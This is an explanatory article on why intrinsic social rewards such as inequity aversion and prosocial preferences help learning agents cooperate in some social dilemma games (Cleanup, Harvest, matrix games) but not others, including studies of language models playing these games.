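# Why intrinsic social rewards help multi-agent learners in some social dilemmas but not others

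## The two games and the idea of a social reward

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly. Overfished waters and neglected irrigation canals are examples. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning study learning programs, called agents, that act in a shared environment. They have built small video games that pose social dilemmas and trained agents to play them. When each agent seeks only its own points, the whole group usually scores poorly. Researchers therefore often add an intrinsic social reward, which is a term in an agent's reward that depends on how the other agents fare or behave.

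The same social reward can help much more in one game than in another. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) penalised agents for unequal earnings in two games: Cleanup, where agents maintain a shared river, and Harvest, where they must avoid overharvesting a shared orchard. A penalty for earning more than others greatly increased cooperation in Cleanup but only slightly in Harvest. A penalty for earning less than others helped a great deal in Harvest but did not help in Cleanup. The two games have since become standard tests for many kinds of social reward, and the difference in results is still a puzzle. Any explanation has to start from how the agents learn and what each game's rules require.

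### How the agents learn

A reinforcement learner begins by acting more or less at random. At every time step it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number, its reward. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. A neural network stores that rule, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. Over an episode, which is one round of play and lasts 1,000 steps in most versions of both games, the agent tries to maximise a discounted sum of rewards:

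V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E stands for the expected value, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets γ to 0.99, a common choice. At that value, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of a point now, and a point 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

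Most of the experiments use independent learners, meaning that each agent has its own network and learns from its own experience. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too. A behavior that earned reward early in training can stop earning it once the others have changed.

Delay causes a separate difficulty. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets its point at once, but the loss comes later, as apples fail to appear over the next several hundred steps. Learning which earlier action caused a later reward or loss is the problem of temporal credit assignment, and it is hard here because so much else happens in between. Delay alone does not prevent these agents from learning, however. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced the game that became Harvest in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool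 resource appropriation*, and they also tested a single agent alone on a small map of it. That agent learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably. A lone agent suffers all the later losses from its own overharvesting, whereas in a group those losses fall on everybody and another agent may have caused them.

The extrinsic reward is the points that the game itself gives. An intrinsic reward is a term that researchers add to those points, and the agent learns from the combination. For example, in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a weighted sum of the game's points and a bonus for changing what other agents do. Researchers judge how well the group did by the extrinsic points alone, because a bonus for being fair or influential does not itself count as a gain in the game.

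### What makes a situation a social dilemma

Hughes and colleagues (2018) define a sequential social dilemma, one that plays out over many time steps, by comparing payoffs. Sort the possible policies into cooperative and defecting ones. Let k be the number of other players who cooperate, and write C(k) and D(k) for what a player then earns by cooperating or by defecting. In a group of N players, three conditions must hold:

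1. Everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting: C(N−1) > D(0).
2. Everyone cooperating beats being the only cooperator: C(N−1) > C(0).
3. At least one motive to defect exists. Greed means D(k) > C(k) when k is large, so that a player gains by exploiting cooperators. Fear means D(k) > C(k) when k is small, so that a player defects to avoid being exploited.

A Schelling diagram plots C(k) and D(k) against k. Suppose each of four players can give up 4 points to add 2 points to every player's score, including their own.

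| Number of others who contribute (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings if you contribute, C(k) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Earnings if you hold back, D(k) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A diagram of these payoffs has two parallel rising lines, with the defectors' line on top. Both lines rise because every contribution helps everyone. Each player gets 4 if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does, so the first condition holds, and the lone contributor's −2 satisfies the second. Greed appears at the right-hand edge, where holding back earns 6 and contributing earns 4. Fear appears at the left-hand edge, where holding back earns 0 and contributing earns −2. Either motive can exist without the other. If the lone contributor earned 1 instead of −2, only greed would remain, and a player would do better to contribute when nobody else did but to hold back when the other three contributed. If the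 lone free rider earned 3 instead of 6, greed would vanish, and contributing would be the best choice as long as everyone else could be relied on to contribute too.

Now suppose each player receives a social reward equal to its own points plus half the points of the three others. When the other three contribute, contributing is worth 4 + ½(4 + 4 + 4) = 10 and holding back is worth 6 + ½(2 + 2 + 2) = 9. When nobody else contributes, contributing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. Contributing is worth one point more in every column, so the dilemma disappears. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) describes this change with terms from social psychology. The "given" payoffs are set by the rules of the game, and the player acts on the "effective" payoffs, which include its concern for others.

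Learners in a grid game never see the payoff table. They have to discover by trial and error that cleaning or restraint raises other agents' rewards, and they can fail to discover this even when the effective payoffs favour cooperation. A social reward strong enough to produce cooperation in one game may therefore fail in another.

### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues (2018) follow an older division of social dilemmas into two types. They use Cleanup as an example of a public goods dilemma, in which group members must make a personal sacrifice to provide something all can use. Their example of a commons dilemma is Harvest, in which members must hold back from using up a shared resource. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast, identifying the risk as under-provision in Cleanup and overexploitation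 in Harvest.

In the 2018 versions, five agents move around a two-dimensional grid, and each sees only a 15-by-15-cell window. An apple is worth 1 point. Each agent also has a fining beam. If the beam hits another agent, the user loses 1 point and the target loses 50. A miss has no penalty. One successful fine therefore removes as many points as 51 apples add, so the points earned can be well below the number of apples eaten.

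**Cleanup** has an orchard and, some distance away, a river (called an aquifer in the 2018 paper). A new patch of waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Agents can remove waste with a cleaning beam, but its range is short, so they have to leave the orchard to use it. Cleaning earns no points. At the rate waste appears, a group must remove roughly 500 patches per episode to keep the river as it is.

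Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of these and other games, write the growth rule out. If f is the polluted share of the river, the probability that an apple grows is

P = P_max × (f − θ_d) / (θ_r − θ_d), held between 0 and P_max,

where θ_d is the pollution level at which growth stops and θ_r the level at which it reaches its maximum. With θ_d at 0.4 and θ_r at 0, a river one-fifth covered in waste yields apples at half the maximum rate. (Anyone rebuilding the original should know that its supplement prints the growth probability as 0.125x, with x the saturation of the river. Read literally, that would make a dirtier river grow more apples. The main text has growth falling as waste rises.)

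The versions start in different states, which makes a large difference to learning. In the 2018 game, each episode starts with the waste just past the level at which apples stop growing, so the group gets no apples to learn from until an agent happens to clean. Guo and colleagues instead keep the river clean for the first 50 steps.

**Harvest** has only an orchard. An apple regrows where other apples are still standing nearby, within two cells in the 2018 version, and the chance depends on how many there are. With none, it is zero for the rest of the episode. The probabilities per step have changed from one version to the next:

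| Apples standing nearby | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Hughes and colleagues (2018) | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Guo and colleagues | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the 2018 version, an empty cell with three apples around it refills after 20 steps on average. With two apples the wait is 50 steps, and with one it is 200. Thinning out a patch therefore slows its regrowth long before the patch dies. The apples in that version form loosely connected regions, and a careful group picks from the dense parts and leaves the apples that link the regions. McKee and colleagues use a variant, HarvestPatch, in which the patches are separate, so each survives or runs out independently of the others. The main decision there is whether to eat the last apple of a patch. The sanction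 was also different in the 2017 game, where the beam removed its target from play for 25 steps and took no points away.

Perolat and colleagues use the economics of shared resources to explain why agents tend towards overuse. An agent keeps everything it takes but bears only a share of the damage. If eating a certain apple means that five agents lose three future apples, split evenly between them, the eater gains 1 apple and loses 0.6. It therefore eats the apple, even though the group ends up with two fewer apples overall.

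The costs and benefits of cooperating fall differently in the two games.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative behaviour | Go to the river and remove waste | Leave apples standing where few remain |
| Who pays | The cleaner, in apples it could have picked meanwhile | The agent that holds back, one apple at a time |
| Who gains | Whoever is in the orchard afterwards | Whoever is nearby when the apples regrow |
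| When | Cost now, gain once new apples have grown | Cost now, gain after regrowth, if nobody else takes the apple first |

The last cell in the table marks an asymmetry between cleaning and restraint. Cleaning needs only enough agents to keep up with new waste, because waste that one agent removes stays removed whatever the others do. Restraint needs nearly every agent, because another agent can still eat an apple that one has spared.

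Both games are also intertemporal social dilemmas, which means defecting is always the better choice over a short enough horizon. An agent gets more reward over the next ten steps by staying in the orchard than by walking to the river, and more immediate reward by eating the last apple than by leaving it.

Cleanup is only partly a public goods game. The public good is the growth rate of the apples, as Hughes and colleagues (2025) point out. A clean river speeds up growth for everyone, and one agent's benefit from it takes nothing from another's. But each apple can feed only one agent, and agents must go to the orchard to get apples, so nobody can clean and eat at the same time. Perolat and colleagues distinguish problems of provision, which concern keeping up the supply of a resource, from problems of appropriation, which concern who gets to take what. Cleanup has a provision problem in the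 river and an appropriation problem in the orchard. Unlike in Harvest, heavy picking does not slow growth. It only leaves less for the cleaners when they come back. A social reward can thus solve the provision problem and leave the appropriation problem unsolved, with some agents cleaning while others eat. Because Cleanup contains both problems, its label varies in the literature. Guo and colleagues, for example, describe it as a public goods game and then list it under the tragedy of the commons.

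### Greed and fear in the two games

Neither game has a single action that counts as cooperating, so Hughes and colleagues (2018) had to create cooperators and defectors to draw a Schelling diagram for each game. In Harvest, they made cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made defectors by removing some agents' cleaning beam, and gave the other agents a small group reward so that they would clean. They then measured what each type earned in groups with different numbers of cooperators and defectors, and found that both games met the definition of a social dilemma.

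For Cleanup there are also figures from people. Hughes and colleagues (2025) had 120 participants play it in groups of five, classed anyone who cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode as a cooperator, and counted apples eaten as the payoff. The corners of the resulting diagram look like this:

| Apples eaten, on average | All others defect | All others cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 150.0 | 372.2 |
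| Player defects | 109.6 | 465.5 |

Players in Cleanup have a greed motive to defect, since a lone free rider eats about 93 more apples than a player in a fully cooperating group. They have no fear motive, because someone who cleans while four others shirk still eats more than a player in a group of shirkers. The cleaning produces apples, and the cleaner gets some of them. The "defectors" in these groups could each clean for up to 75 steps, which is presumably why a group of them still found over a hundred apples apiece. The agents in the 2018 study showed the same pattern, in which greed is the motive that makes Cleanup a dilemma.

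Guo and colleagues drew diagrams for both games using trained agents. The cooperators came from groups trained on the total reward of all agents, and the defectors from groups in which each agent learned from its own reward. The diagram for Clean Up again showed greed. At least three agents had to clean before apples would grow, and once enough did, an agent earned more reward by staying in the orchard. The diagram for their open-field version of Harvest showed fear. An agent earned more by cooperating if all the others cooperated, but more by defecting once some of them defected. A single defector was enough to do severe harm, because it ate the last apples that the others had left.

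The game can be described in terms of both temptation and fear because the two descriptions cover different stretches of time. Eating the last apple in a patch is tempting because it gives an immediate reward. A Schelling diagram shows the return from a whole policy over a whole episode, and by the end of the episode a single agent that overeats in a careful group has also lost the apples that its patches would have grown.

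There is strong evidence for greed in Cleanup, since it appears in people and in two separate sets of trained agents. The evidence for fear in Harvest is weaker. Jaques and colleagues read the 2018 diagrams of both games as showing that even exploited agents earn more than agents in a group where everyone defects, which would mean agents have little reason for fear in either game. The two results need not conflict, because apples regrow more slowly in the version of Harvest by Guo and colleagues, and their cooperators learned restraint, while the 2018 cooperators had it forced on them. The motive to defect in Harvest may therefore depend on the version of the game.

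### Measuring how a group does

The main measure is usually the collective return, the sum of all agents' extrinsic rewards over an episode. It depends on group size, map and regrowth rates, so totals from different papers are rarely comparable. Papers often also report two other measures, both from Perolat and colleagues.

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns. If Rᵢ is the return of agent i and N the number of agents,

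E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

An equality of 1 means that all agents earn the same. In a group of five where four agents earn 100 each and the fifth earns nothing, equality is still 0.8. If one agent earns everything, it is 0.2.

Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that eats at a steady pace through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, and one that eats most of the apples early scores much less. The measure suits Harvest better than Cleanup, and it has to be read alongside the collective return, because agents that eat very little can still score high by eating late.

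A high collective return can hide large inequality between agents. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained five agents on Clean Up with a reward for the average outcome of the others. The group ate 1,530 apples, or about 300 per agent, the most of any configuration they compared in detail. But the poorest agent ate none, and the richest ate a third of the apples while cleaning almost nothing. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Mohamed and colleagues therefore also report the return of the lowest-earning agent.

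In Harvest, the total reward can also mislead. Jaques and colleagues found runs with very high collective reward in which one agent had never learned to pick apples. With one fewer agent picking, the others could harvest sustainably without more restraint. Jaques and colleagues discarded such runs, as Hughes and colleagues had done in 2018.

### Two senses of carrying over

The question of whether a social reward "carries over" from one dilemma to another can mean two things. The first is whether agents that have finished learning can cope with an unfamiliar situation. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) measures this with a suite of more than 50 games and more than 250 test scenarios. Agents can train in a game for any length of time, then play the same game with partners they have never met. A good score means that their behaviour still works with new partners.

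The other sense concerns the reward function. Researchers take a function that produced cooperation in one game, use it to train new agents from scratch in another, and see whether those agents also cooperate. Almost all the evidence on Cleanup and Harvest is of this kind. A reward function can do well on this test even if the agents it produces would do badly with agents they hadn't trained with.

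When researchers test "the same reward function" in two games, they usually keep the formula but retune its strength for each game. For example, McKee and colleagues ran a separate search in each game for the weight on their social term, and settled on 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. Such a search makes a badly chosen weight a less likely explanation if the reward fails in the second game, but it is also partly responsible if the reward succeeds.

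## Two-player games: which motive to defect each preference removes

When two players each choose to cooperate or defect, simple arithmetic is enough to show how a social reward changes their incentives. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward), and if both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Greed is a motive to defect when T is larger than R, and fear is a motive when P is larger than S.

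In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players have both motives to defect, fear and greed. In the Stag Hunt, they have only fear. Two hunters who go after a stag together do best, but a hunter who goes alone does worse than one who stays behind to forage. In Chicken, players have only greed. Each does best by holding out while the other gives way, but both get their worst payoff if neither gives way.

### Guilt, envy and concern for the other player

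The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt wrote down the usual formula for inequity aversion in 1999. For two players it subtracts two penalties from a player's own points:

U = own − β × max(own − other, 0) − α × max(other − own, 0)

The β term penalizes an agent for being ahead (advantageous inequity aversion) and works roughly like guilt. The α term penalizes it for being behind (disadvantageous inequity aversion) and is closer to envy.

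Suppose the other player cooperates. Cooperating then brings R, and since both players earn the same there is no penalty. Defecting brings T but puts the player T − S points ahead, so it is worth T − β(T − S). Cooperation is the better reply when

β > (T − R) / (T − S).

If the other player defects, defecting as well brings P, again with no gap. Cooperating brings S and leaves the player behind, so it is worth S − α(T − S). Neither value includes guilt, so guilt cannot remove fear, however strong it is, and wherever P is larger than S, mutual defection stays an equilibrium (neither player gains by switching alone). Guilt affects a player's choice only when the other player cooperates, and in 2018 Hughes and colleagues based their many-player argument about Cleanup and Harvest on a similar point.

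In a single round between two players, envy can only make cooperation harder, because it widens the fear gap from P − S to P − S + α(T − S) and leaves greed unchanged. The help it gave agents in Harvest must therefore come from something the payoff table doesn't include.

A prosocial reward adds a share of the other player's points: U = own + η × other. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth R + ηR and defecting T + ηS. Against a defector, cooperating is worth S + ηT and defecting P + ηP. Rearranging gives a cutoff for each motive:

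- greed disappears when η > (T − R) / (R − S)
- fear disappears when η > (P − S) / (T − P)

In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) derives the same two cutoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the motive worth more points has the higher cutoff and disappears last. That motive is greed if T − R is larger than P − S.

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Guilt removes greed once β passes 2/5, or 0.4. The prosocial reward removes fear once η passes 1/4 and greed once it passes 2/3. (An η of 2/3 is the same as keeping 60% of one's own reward and giving away the rest, which is how the self-interest level expresses the requirement for larger groups.) The effective payoffs look like this:

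| Outcome for the player | Points only | Guilt, β = 0.5 | Prosocial, η = 0.5 | Prosocial, η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| The game this makes | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken | No dilemma: cooperating is always better |

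Guilt turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game, in which each player wants to do whatever the other does. A moderate prosocial reward turns it into Chicken, in which players are still tempted to free-ride but are no longer afraid to cooperate. Only a stronger prosocial reward makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

The other two games require less from a social preference. The payoffs in the last three rows below come from *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023), which calls its version of Chicken the Volunteer's Dilemma.

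| Game | T, R, P, S | β to remove greed | η to remove greed | η to remove fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, above | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 5, 2, 1 | no greed | no greed | 0.5 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 5, 4, 1, 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | no fear |

Envy can also add a motive to defect that is absent from the game's payoffs. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a lone volunteer gets 2 points and the free rider gets 5, while mutual defection gives each player 1. If α is above 1/3, envy of the free rider makes the volunteer prefer mutual defection.

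Where two equilibria exist, the outcome depends on where the players start. A player should cooperate if the other is likely enough to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with β = 0.5, cooperating with a cooperator gains half a point over defecting, and cooperating with a defector loses a whole point, so the required chance is at least two-thirds. With β = 1, the gain grows to 3 points and a one-in-four chance is enough. Guilt can therefore make cooperation much easier to reach without removing fear. This is also true in the Stag Hunt, which has no greed for guilt to remove. There, a β of 0.5 lowers the required chance from 50% to 29%, while an α of 0.5 with no guilt raises it to 71%.

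### Prosocial learners in the Stag Hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied players who gradually update their beliefs about each other. They proved that the more either player cares about the other, the wider the range of starting beliefs that leads to joint hunting, and that if even one player cares enough, joint hunting becomes the only outcome the pair can settle into, excluding starting beliefs of complete certainty.

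They then trained pairs of simple learners on a Stag Hunt in which hunting together earned each player 2 points and foraging earned 1 point whatever the partner did. They varied the payoff for hunting alone. Their prosocial agents weighted both players' points equally, equivalent to η = 1.

In these payoffs T and P are both 1, so the cutoff for removing fear has zero in its denominator and no finite η is large enough. Hunting alone hurts the hunter without helping the forager, who gets 1 point either way. A prosocial reward still helps, because it makes a player unwilling to forage while the partner hunts alone. For example, if a lone hunter loses 2 points, a selfish player needs a 75% chance that the partner will hunt before choosing to hunt, and a prosocial player needs 37.5%.

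Accordingly, pairs of selfish learners settled on foraging more often as the payoff for hunting alone got worse. Prosocial rewards made joint hunting more likely but did not guarantee it. Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. This makes sense in a Stag Hunt, because even a selfish agent prefers to hunt when it can rely on its partner to hunt too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, as Peysakhovich and Lerer point out, a selfish agent would exploit its prosocial partner instead.

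With five players, making one agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted when the other four each played only with that agent. It had little effect when everyone played with everyone.

The prosocial reward failed in the weak-link game, in which five players each choose an effort level from 0 to 5. Each player receives a benefit set by the lowest effort in the group, minus a deduction for their own effort. Groups coordinated poorly even when all five agents were prosocial and the benefit had a large multiplier. The payoff rule suggests why. If everyone is at level 1 and one player moves up to level 2, that player's payoff falls and nobody gains, because the move helps only if all the others make it too. Concern for others discourages a player from lowering the group's minimum, but it gives no reason to raise effort alone.

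### Moral rewards in three dilemmas

Tennant and colleagues compared the same set of social rewards across all three games. Their agents were very simple learners that remembered only the last pair of moves and kept a running estimate of how good each action was in that situation. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, choosing moves entirely at random at first and never at random by the end, and the researchers repeated each pairing 100 times.

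A selfish agent learned from its own points. A "Utilitarian" agent learned from the sum of both players' points, a prosocial reward with η = 1. An "equality" agent learned from a score that is 1 when both earn the same and falls as the gap grows. Two more agents were scored on their actions. One lost 5 points for defecting against a player who had cooperated in the previous round, and the other gained 5 points each time it cooperated.

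The sum of points exceeds every cutoff in the table above, so the Utilitarian agents should always cooperate, and they did so in all three games against every partner.

| Result at the end of training, share of runs | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Utilitarian agents both cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two equality agents both defect | 50% | 40% | 48% |
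| Selfish agent exploits a Utilitarian one | 100% | 56–57% | up to 43% |

The equality agents show the weakness of rewarding only fairness. Their reward leaves out their own points, so two defectors with 1 point each get the same reward as two cooperators with 4 each. As a result, about half of the pairs ended up defecting together. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, two equality agents did so more often than an equality agent paired with a selfish one, although mutual defection is the worst outcome in the game for both players. An agent with ordinary guilt would also count its own points, so it would get a higher reward from mutual cooperation.

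In longer runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the equality agents slowly moved to full cooperation. Tennant and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier results to unfinished learning, but nothing in the payoff table explains why the agents would move toward cooperation.

Against a selfish partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equality agent's preference for fairness protected it from exploitation. It defected every time, while the Utilitarian agent and the two rule-followers kept cooperating and lost every time. Results from pairs may be too pessimistic, since *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) reports that some kinds of moral agent can steer selfish ones towards cooperation in mixed populations.

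The selfish agents deviate from the predictions more clearly. Facing a reliable cooperator, a selfish player should always defect in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 4, and always cooperate in the Stag Hunt, where cooperating pays 5 and defecting pays 4. In both games, the agents split roughly evenly between cooperating and defecting. Early in training the partner moves at random, and against a random partner both actions average 3 points in these two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating averages 2 and defecting averages 3. So in the first two games the selfish agents probably settled on one action by chance before their partners became predictable, then explored too little to correct it. If so, 10,000 rounds can be too few for a learner to solve even a game with four payoffs.

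### People and language models

The sequential Prisoner's Dilemma separates the two comparisons cleanly, because the second player knows what the first has done. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, reprint results from an earlier experiment in which 112 people played six versions of it. Sorting the versions by the guilt needed to remove greed gives this:

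| T, R, P, S | β needed | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 0.08 | 50% | 4% |
| 90, 75, 30, 10 | 0.19 | 40% | 1% |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | 0.25 | 29% | 13% |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 0.31 | 31% | 3% |
| 90, 55, 20, 10 | 0.44 | 20% | 6% |
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 0.56 | 15% | 10% |

As the required β rises, fewer people return cooperation, with one small exception. Hardly anyone cooperates after a defection. A fixed concern for the other player's points cannot explain both columns. In the second row, 40% of people returned cooperation, which requires an η above 0.23. In the first row, an η above 0.20 would be enough for someone to cooperate with a defector, but only 4% did. Guilt explains the difference, but a habit of returning favours would too.

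Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, play the same six games. It cooperated after cooperation 98% of the time and after defection 2% of the time. Fitting a formula with guilt, envy and a moral term to its choices in these and two other types of game gave a β of 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. The model's β is higher than is needed in any of the six games. However, its behavior depended on the wording of the instructions. When it was given the exact instructions that the human participants had read, it also kept cooperating after defections.

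Such habits can disappear when a model is trained to increase its own points. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models on three two-player dilemmas, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and all of them learned to play greedily.

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used moral rewards instead. Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The reward was the model's own points in some runs, the sum of both players' points in others, and in others a 3-point penalty for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. In the main tests, the training partner copied the model's previous move. After training, they tested each model on four other games, with new names for the actions and a partner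 that moved at random.

The penalty carried over well, and models trained on it almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games. The model trained on the sum cooperated nearly all the time, even where this lowered the sum. In one test game, it cooperated even though joint defection gives each player 4 points and joint cooperation only 1. It also cooperated in the test version of Chicken, where T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = 1. Two cooperators there earn 4 points between them, while a cooperator and a defector earn 5, so a player maximising the sum should defect against a cooperator. The sum corresponds to an η of 1, which is below the greed cutoff of 2.

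Training had apparently taught the model to choose a particular action rather than to maximize the summed reward. It may have partly learned the action's position in the payoff table, because when the researchers reversed the order of both rows and columns, the model trained on its own points looked more cooperative than the models trained on moral rewards. These results concern whether a trained policy carries over to a new game. A new agent trained on the summed reward in the game that favours joint defection would have received 8 for joint defection and 2 for joint cooperation, and could have learned to defect.

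Selfishness carried over to other games no better when Lu and colleagues taught it to GPT-4o. They used 400 worked examples of self-interested play in the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, with no reward signal. Afterwards the model never cooperated as second mover in that game. But in trust games, where the second player can share the proceeds of an investment or keep everything, it shared them 55% of the time, although keeping everything always gave it a higher payoff. It also turned down every offer of 15 points in a bargaining game where refusing left it with 10.

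### Time, exploration and physical roles

Payoff tables treat cooperation as a single act, which is one reason Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) gave in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* for studying games that unfold over time. In a table, both players receive their points in the same round as the choice that produced them. The designer can also easily write a reward for cooperating, because one action is already labelled "cooperate". Neither is true of Cleanup or Harvest. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that when an agent has little influence on others' rewards, adding those rewards to its own makes the learning signal noisier and can slow learning.

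A learner in a matrix game will try both actions within a few rounds, but in a grid world it may never find the cooperative one. Peysakhovich and Lerer built a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid, with a stag that moves towards the nearest agent. Two agents who step on the stag together get 5 points each, and an agent who steps on it alone loses points. Making a single agent prosocial helped little, because early in training the agent being chased usually met the stag without its partner and learned to keep away. When the stag ran from the agents instead, joint hunting never emerged, even with fairly large penalties for hunting alone, because two agents moving at random almost never reached the stag together.

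In another of their grid games, called Harvest but unrelated to the orchard game, a young plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it, and a mature one gave 2 points to both players. One prosocial agent was enough to help. Agents wandering at random often came across mature plants, and once one agent waited for plants to mature, the other easily learned to wait as well. The incentives in both grid games resemble a Stag Hunt, so the difference came from what agents were likely to encounter before learning anything.

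Finally, players in a matrix game can switch roles freely between rounds, whereas an agent cleaning the river in Cleanup has to walk back before it can eat. A group in Cleanup may do best by dividing the labour, and a preference for equal earnings can work against that. A small example is the version of Chicken in which the pair earns 5 points in total if only one player defects and 4 if both cooperate. A player whose β is above 0.67 will not defect against a cooperator there, so the pair earns one point less.

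## Inequity aversion in Harvest and Cleanup

Guilt and envy change a payoff table in different ways, and they also had different effects on learning agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave the two penalties to separate groups of agents and compared the results. (This is the preprint of the 2018 paper described earlier. By publication, "resolves" in the title had become "improves cooperation in", which is closer to what the experiments found.)

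Hughes et al. (2018) expected guilt to work directly, by making defection less attractive to the guilty agent. They expected envy to work indirectly, by giving an agent a reason to fine agents that are ahead of it.

Hughes and colleagues also expected both penalties to make temporal credit assignment easier. Earnings become unequal as soon as a defector starts eating more than the others, so the penalty arrives at about the same time as the extra apples, long before the orchard fails.

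### Comparing earnings over time

For a group of N players, the Fehr–Schmidt formula averages the penalties over the other N − 1. Hughes and colleagues applied it at every time step t:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

The extrinsic reward of agent i at that step is rᵢ(t), and the sums run over the other agents. As before, α is the weight on envy and β the weight on guilt. The penalties compare smoothed records of each agent's recent rewards:

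eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t)

An agent's record at each step is its previous record multiplied by γλ, plus the reward it has just earned. Here γ is the discount factor and λ is another number below 1 that the researchers choose.

The smoothing is necessary because agents that eat equally fast rarely eat on the same step. Suppose agent A eats an apple at step 10 and agent B eats one at step 12. Without smoothing, A would be penalized for being ahead at step 10 and B for being ahead at step 12, although they have earned the same amount, so guilt would be little more than a penalty on every apple.

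The 2018 paper gives no values for γ and λ, but *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with three of the same authors, uses 0.975 for their product. With that value, A's record falls only from 1 to 0.95 by the time B eats, leaving a gap of 0.05. A lead halves in about 27 steps, so the agents compare recent earnings rather than totals for the episode.

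With a steady reward, an agent's record can grow to 40 times its reward per step, because 1/(1 − 0.975) = 40. An agent that eats one apple every four steps therefore reaches a record of about 10. In a group with records of 10, 6, 6, 2 and 2, an agent with a record of 6 trails one agent by 4 points and leads two others by 4 points each, so its average shortfall across the other four agents is 1 and its average lead is 2. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At those weights, this agent would lose 5 points per step to envy and only 0.1 to guilt, compared with the 1 point it gets for eating an apple.

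### Results with five agents

The five agents learned independently using A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which evaluates each action against a learned estimate of future reward. Each agent gathered experience through 24 copies playing separate games at once. Every agent could see the smoothed reward records of all five players. Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately and varied how many of the five agents had the penalty, leaving the rest selfish.

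| Penalty | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt, for being ahead | Large gain, but most of the group must have it | Slight gain with all five agents |
| Envy, for being behind | No gain | Large gain, even with one envious agent |

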